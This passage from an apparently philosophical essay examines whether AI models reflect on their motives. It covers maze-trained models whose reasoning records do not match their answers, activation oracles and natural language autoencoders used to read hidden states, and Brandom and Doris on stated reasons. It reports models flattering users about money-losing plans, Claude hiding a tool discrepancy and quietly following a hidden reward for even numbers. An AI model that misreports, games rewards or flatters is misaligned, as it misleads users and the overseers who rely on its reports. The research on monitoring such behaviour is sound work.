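The models trained on wrong records never produced a valid record, yet they solved slightly more mazes than the models trained on correct ones. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes produced a correct solution with an invalid record. On the hardest mazes in one test, only about half of the correct solutions came with a valid record. Further training that rewarded correct solutions made one set of models more accurate but their records less valid.

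It isn't clear why irrelevant records help, though they may act partly like filler. Consistency seems to matter too, because models did worse when the researchers shuffled only some of the records than when they shuffled all or none.

Models trained only on mazes are a poor guide to models trained on billions of English sentences, which we have good reason to expect will use words in their usual senses. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on the mazes, but the task still used its own artificial notation.

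Given the result, written endorsements need an extra check. Suppose that deleting "I shouldn't praise plans that will cost people their savings" makes the model praise such plans more. The sentence evidently affects the output, but it might only be giving the model room to compute. If its meaning matters, a paraphrase should work about as well, while a sentence of the same length about the weather should not.

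### Reading an endorsement that nobody wrote

If a model may have endorsed or rejected a motive before writing anything, the obvious next step is to look for that decision in its hidden states. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes an ambitious version of this, a "thought logging" system that would take a full description of an AI's computations, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list the AI's propositional attitudes over time. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it will stop. Extended versions would also log the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

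For the flattering model, the log might read:

- believes that each kit loses $3
- wants the user to feel encouraged
- wants not to be moved by that desire, because the user could lose their savings

The last entry would be a higher-order attitude of the kind Frankfurt described, and the model could have it without writing any of it down. Nobody has built such a system. Chalmers notes that even for people there are only piecemeal methods, based largely on behavior and occasionally on known correlations with brain states.

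Some recent methods do part of the job by translating hidden states into English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. An oracle's training included questions about the instructions that a model had received, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after a given stretch of text. In the hardest tests, the information was nowhere in the text that the other model was reading:

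- Some models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model.
- Other models had learned facts about invented people. Given only the hidden states for a name, the oracles for three open models got about 14% of questions about that person right, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

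These results are impressive evidence that a translation can go beyond the visible text, but the scores are far too low to justify trusting a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they don't express uncertainty because they never learned to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the original training data and proposes, among other changes, using hidden states from several layers at once.

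An oracle also needs training questions with known answers. Researchers know what instructions they gave a model, but they have no hidden states labeled "disapproves of its own flattery". To answer whether the model disapproved, the oracle would have to extrapolate from questions about quite different things.

A successor from May 2026 avoids the need for labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state $h$ into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Its attempt is $\hat{h}$, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer $\hat{h}$ comes to $h$. The researchers measure success as

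$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many examples. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Independent checks supported some of the translations. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and a separate method of tracing influences inside the model supported this interpretation.

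In another test, Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the translation so that even numbers brought a penalty, turned the original and edited versions back into hidden states, and used the difference between them to steer Claude. It then gave odd numbers much more often.

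But the translations also contain many false statements. When researchers checked them against the text the model was reading, general themes were right more often than specific details, and the rate of false claims did not fall with training. Nobody can check claims about the model's attitudes this way, because no text contains the right answer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal. The reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right hidden state, and a description can supply this while being wrong about what the state does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without telling anyone what the book argues. The steering experiments don't fully answer this objection. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affected Claude's choice of number, but point out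 that it might have represented the instructions, or a tendency toward some output, rather than a belief about the reward.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of the right hidden state beat descriptions of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was an equally fluent description of the same state with one, two or four claims made false, the true description won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to read a model's endorsements from such descriptions, because "the model is inclined to flatter and approves" differs from "the model is inclined to flatter and disapproves" by a single claim.

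Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved the method by reducing the number of false claims and drawing on several layers and positions at once. They also tested whether translations could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had silently made something up. Early training improved performance on all their tests, but longer training could worsen it on some, so a closer reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful description.

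Even an accurate translation of a hidden state would be in the verbalizer's words. The verbalizer starts by imitating summaries that Claude wrote, and a penalty during training keeps it close to their style. Like any language model, it has also learned many human words for motives. If a hidden state represented only a conflict between the plan's figures and praise for the plan, the verbalizer might write that the model felt guilty about flattering the user. Guilt involves judging oneself, and the hidden state might not contain such a judgment.

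A good translation also wouldn't show that the model had reflected in words, or that it could put its verdict into words itself. A doctor can describe a patient's heart rhythm in terms the patient has never heard. The translation is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by intervening on the state and checking whether that state meets the criteria for reflection.

### Holding a speaker to their reasons

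Wherever the deciding happens, putting a reason into words might still matter because other people can then question it, point out that it conflicts with something the speaker said earlier, and expect the speaker to act on it later.

Robert Brandom made this practice central to his theory of language in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment to defend it if challenged, and others become entitled to rely on it. If Maya tells Dan that she has quit smoking because of her daughter, he may ask why she is holding a cigarette. He could not have challenged her this way if she had resolved to quit without telling him.

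John Doris reaches a related conclusion in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), though he starts out much more skeptical. He thinks people are often badly wrong about why they act, and he rejects the idea that agency depends on accurate reflection. But he thinks people can come to act on their values by explaining themselves to one another, even when the explanations are inaccurate. Maya may really have quit because of something her doctor said. But once she has told everyone she did it for her daughter, she has a reason to live up to that story, and her friends can help hold her to it.

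Something like this can happen in a language model within a conversation. Once a model has written that it won't praise plans that would ruin people, the sentence stays in the text and can affect every later reply. Such effects can be strong. The misleading reasoning that Cox and colleagues planted often overturned an answer the model could have given without any reasoning. But the models followed reasoning they had not produced, whereas Maya would presumably object if Dan claimed she had said something she hadn't. A model's commitment is also weak if it ends with the conversation, which it does unless training or stored notes carry it into the next one.

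The practice of asking for reasons is a strong argument for requiring models to write theirs down, at least for decisions that matter, but a much weaker argument that reflection consists in the writing. Courts often require judges to publish their reasons so that the losing side can see why it lost and can appeal. A judge who thought a case through in silence and announced only the verdict would have failed in that duty, but she would still have reflected on the case.

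Someone who thinks reflection must be put into words could object that being open to challenge is part of taking a stand, as Westlund holds, and not just a benefit to other people. On this view, a silent verdict that no one can question is more like a fixed habit. This objection has some merit, because reflection that never meets an objection can easily go in circles. But Westlund's condition concerns only what an agent could do when challenged, and a model could meet it after reaching its verdict silently.

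Brandom's own theory supports a bolder reply, since he thinks states get their conceptual content from the practice of giving and asking for reasons. If he is right, a creature that had never taken part in that practice could not endorse anything in the full sense. This would be a serious problem for silent reflection in animals, but less of a problem for Maya, who has argued with people all her life and can now apply what she learned without speaking. We can't easily tell whether a language model takes part in the practice or only imitates it, but the same doubt would apply to a model that wrote out all its reasoning.

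Stated reasons can be useful for accountability even when they come after the decision. Judges may also decide before they write their opinions, and an appeal court can still overturn a ruling because the published reasoning is bad. If the flattering model's stated reason for praising the meal kits is that beginners need encouragement, the user can reply that this beginner is about to lose $3 on every sale. The model's developers can check whether it still praises such plans when encouragement would plainly do harm.
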